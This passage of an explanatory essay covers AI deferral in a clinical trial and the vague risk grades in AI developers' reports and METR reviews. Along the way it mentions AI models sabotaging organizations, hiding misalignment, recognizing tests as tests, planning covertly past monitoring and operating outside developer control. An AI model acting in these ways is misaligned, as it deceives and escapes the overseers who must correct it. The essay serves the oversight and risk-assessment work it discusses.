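| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated patients who did not have the condition | Failed to treat patients who had it |
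|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral reduced unnecessary treatment to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did when working alone. The paper's full title attributes an increase in false negatives (missed conditions) to selective prediction. That increase is relative to no AI, and the rate was almost the same when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Deferral therefore looks better than showing a wrong score and worse than leaving the AI out, although the comparison with no AI excludes cases where the AI's advice was right and may have helped.

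Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making them confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The scores that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. A supervisor could make either mistake when reading a report that covers two parts of a login service and defers on the third.

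The trial also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong, so it would probably hide many more right answers, as the language model did in the simulation described earlier.

Experience may help people interpret deferral. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before were as accurate when the AI deferred as they were without AI, while the others regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost when they saw the wrong scores. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. A more explicit instruction, such as "The AI has not assessed heart failure. Check for it yourself," might help the others.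 Jabbour and colleagues did not test one, but in the earlier road-salting experiments, warnings worked best when they also gave a probability.

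## Can overseers tell how large a risk AI developers are reporting?

Company boards, outside reviewers and governments have to judge whole AI systems, and much of what they know comes from uncertainty reports that the developers write themselves. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, and some also publish risk reports that cover all their models. These documents assess the risk of disasters, but they often describe its size in only a word or two.

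The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) graded four threats from the company's Claude models.

| Threat | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage an organization that uses them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI models rapidly speed up research | "Very low" |
| AI models help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI models help people make new kinds of these weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

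The summary then describes all four risks as "low", so "low" apparently includes "very low", much as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely". The summary doesn't give a probability for any of the grades.

### What the words leave open

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. California's law on advanced AI has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Someone who read Anthropic's term using the legal definition would think of a much more probable event than Anthropic meant.

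In the February report, Anthropic concentrates on kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50% or more. This percentage is a relative increase, and the definition doesn't include a starting likelihood, so overseers can't tell from it how much the probability of a catastrophe would rise. A 50% increase would take a likelihood of 0.1% to 0.15%, an extra chance of 1 in 2,000, but it would take a likelihood of 10% to 15%, an extra chance of 1 in 20, which is 100 times larger.

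For each threat, Anthropic also assesses the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The first could be 0.1% and the second 2%, but the summary has only one grade per threat.

The grades also have no stated time period. A model that sabotaged safety research this year might not cause a disaster until years later, but a reader might assume that each grade covers only the three to six months that Anthropic expected between reports.

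These gaps could change a board's decision. Suppose delaying a new model would cost a company $100 million and remove the risk of a $100 billion disaster. Delay is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. At a probability of 0.01%, going ahead would lose $10 million on average, and at 1% it would lose $1 billion. "Very low" could describe either probability, so the board can't tell from the grade whether to delay.

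### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic graded the overall risk from a newer model as "very low, but higher" than before. This wording could describe a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.01% to 0.5%. In August, the company raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This category covers harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the higher grade as an increase in risk and noted that Anthropic had cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

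Anthropic concluded in its August report that its detailed claims supported a grade of "very low", but then assessed the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The change from "very low" to "low" therefore reflected weaker evidence, either as well as or instead of a higher central estimate. The climate experts in Kause and colleagues' survey similarly merged likelihood and evidence.

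Axios may have been right, because greater uncertainty can raise the average probability. Suppose three assessors initially put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, for an average of 0.2%. After the incidents, the third assessor raises the estimate to 3%. The middle estimate is still 0.2%, but the average is now 1.1%. A board that cares about average losses should respond to that increase. It should also know that the increase comes from one assessor's doubts, which more testing might settle.

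The overall grade may also have been "low" because the report separately grades the risk of misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model as "low". As thezvi points out, a total that includes a "low" risk can't be less than "low", however small the other parts are. A reader can't tell from the grade alone how much is due to this risk and how much to uncertainty.

Anthropic's August report also defines risk as expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths both average 1,000 deaths, so they should get the same grade under this definition, although a government would prepare for them very differently.

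### Adding up the words

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall grade on smaller claims, many of which contain probability phrases. One claim is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic knowing. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, or prevented. To estimate the risk, a reader must multiply the probability that the misalignment exists by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm nobody would prevent.

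Suppose Anthropic means 2% by "very unlikely" and 60% by "somewhat likely", so that mitigation leaves 40% of the harm. Multiplying 2% by 40% gives 0.8%, before allowing for the size of the harm. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33%, as the typical Illinois volunteer did, would get 13%. thezvi rejected the claim about mitigation, arguing that it is hard to prevent harm from misalignment that nobody has noticed, but conceded that "somewhat likely" isn't very likely. Without a number, it is hard to tell how far apart the two sides are.

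The "very unlikely" claim itself rests on four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately misaligned test models, the training process and Anthropic's alignment tests. Two of the arguments conclude that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. For example, suppose the starting probability is 50%, and that on their own two of the arguments would each lower it to 30% and the other two to 40%. The odds after all four arguments would be

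(30/70) × (30/70) × (40/60) × (40/60) ≈ 0.08,

or a probability of about 8%.

But the arguments aren't fully independent. According to thezvi, the August report acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities, such as planning without leaving traces that Anthropic could detect. If all four arguments depended entirely on the models lacking such abilities and added nothing to one another, the probability would stay at about 30%. Whether the word "very" is justified therefore depends on how much the arguments overlap, and giving numbers would require estimating that overlap.

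### Agreement with the estimate, doubts about the evidence

METR, which evaluates AI systems and developers' claims about them, has reviewed several of these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August grade in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

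A doctor can, without contradiction, think a lump is probably harmless and also think an examination without a biopsy isn't enough to rule out cancer. The IPCC would report the first judgment as a likelihood and the second as a level of confidence. A single rating of "low" can't convey both, because it could mean that assessors have studied the risk thoroughly and found it small, or that their best guess is small but the next test might overturn it. A board has more reason to pay for further tests in the second case.

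Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This makes the grade less informative, even if it is correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and an assessment grades all 90 safe models and 8 of the dangerous ones as "low". Of the 98 models with a "low" grade, 8 are dangerous, so the grade reduces the probability of danger only from 10% to about 8%. If only one dangerous model were graded "low", the probability would fall to about 1%.

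The reviewers agreed with the grade mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so their agreement may not extend to a more capable model. They also describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR's other reviews also separate the conclusion from the argument for it. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, separately rates the rigor of the argument, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement with the claim. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its grade of "very low".

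For the August edition, METR had access to extensive non-public data on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but considers it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the threshold is defined, reviewers can gather evidence about whether it has been crossed. But "plausible" is a vague description of probability, and a government that must act once a threshold has probably been crossed would need to know whether METR meant 20% or 60%.

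### Different scales elsewhere

OpenAI's best-known grades, from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, rate what a model is capable of rather than how likely a disaster is. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This definition of harm is clearer than Anthropic's "plain meaning", but the grade doesn't include a probability. An official who sees "low" in an Anthropic report and "High" in an OpenAI system card may conclude that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, even though the two models could be equally risky.

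In January 2025, a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, which describes disagreement among experts about the risk of losing control of AI in the next several years. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Readers can see that experts disagree, which a single grade such as "low" would conceal. But those who call the risk "modest" and those who call it "likely" might have similar probabilities in mind.

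METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment, is more specific about dates and events. It assesses the risk of "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents operating outside their developer's control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Anthropic's August report similarly covers the situation up to July 15. Such dates prevent readers from applying an old verdict to a new model, but readers also need to know by what date the harm would occur.

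### Rewriting a risk statement

A developer could make the statement "The risk from misalignment is low" more useful in four steps. The figures and findings below are invented.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Name the event and the period | "We assessed whether one of our models will tamper with code, data or research between September 2026 and February 2027, and thereby cause a disaster by the end of 2031. We count any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people or does more than $100 billion of damage." |
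| Give a word and a number together | "There is a very small chance of this (0.5%, or 5 in 1,000). Our assessors' estimates ranged from 0.2% to 2%." |
| State the quality of the evidence separately | "The evidence is limited, because the models may have recognized many of our tests as tests. Our assessors mostly agreed on what the results meant." |
| Say what would change the estimate | "We assume that our models can't hide their plans from our monitoring. If tests show that they can, we will raise the estimate above 2%." |

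The statement refers to the total risk from the company's models, not the amount they add to the risk from other developers. It also gives the source of the range, which should keep readers from mistaking the range for a general definition of "very small". "A very small chance" is safer than "very unlikely", which would focus readers on the event not happening.

The board with a threshold of 0.1% can now decide to delay the model, since even the lowest estimate is 0.2%. A board with a threshold of 5% can go ahead. For a board with a threshold of 1%, the average estimate is low enough to go ahead, but some assessors put the risk above 1%, so further tests may be worthwhile.

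The case for this format rests on inference from other fields. The experiments described above on probability phrases and AI confidence did not use developers' risk reports, and there is no well-known study of how boards or officials read such reports. These readers may be more careful than online volunteers, and they can ask the developers what a word means. But the climate experts in Kause and colleagues' study often misapplied their own scale.

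### The objection of false precision

Developers have a serious reason to avoid numbers, because a printed "0.5%" could make a guess look like a measurement. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and experience can't easily correct a bad estimate. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.99% if the risk is 0.01%, so an assessor learns almost nothing from one such year about which figure is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because AI systems that improve themselves might suddenly become far more capable.

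But a developer that writes "very low" has also guessed a probability, without telling readers what it is. A wide range can show how rough the guess is and still be useful. In the example, the assessors' estimates differ by a factor of ten, yet two of the three boards could decide from the range alone. An honest range of 0.001% to 5% would not help most boards much, but they would at least know that the developer couldn't rule out a 5% risk.

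Readers may overlook the width of a range, so authors should also describe the evidence in words. A range can also be too narrow. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probabilities of severe accidents at nuclear power plants. A review panel later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for part of the study. Still, the study's explicit numbers and assumptions gave the reviewers something specific to criticize.

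Cotra considers AI companies' claims about risk too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". Cotra mainly proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without trusting the authors' judgment. Numerical risk estimates would complement this, because a reviewer who reads the same test results and arrives at 5% can see that they clearly disagree with a company that wrote 0.5%, whereas both might have called the risk "low".
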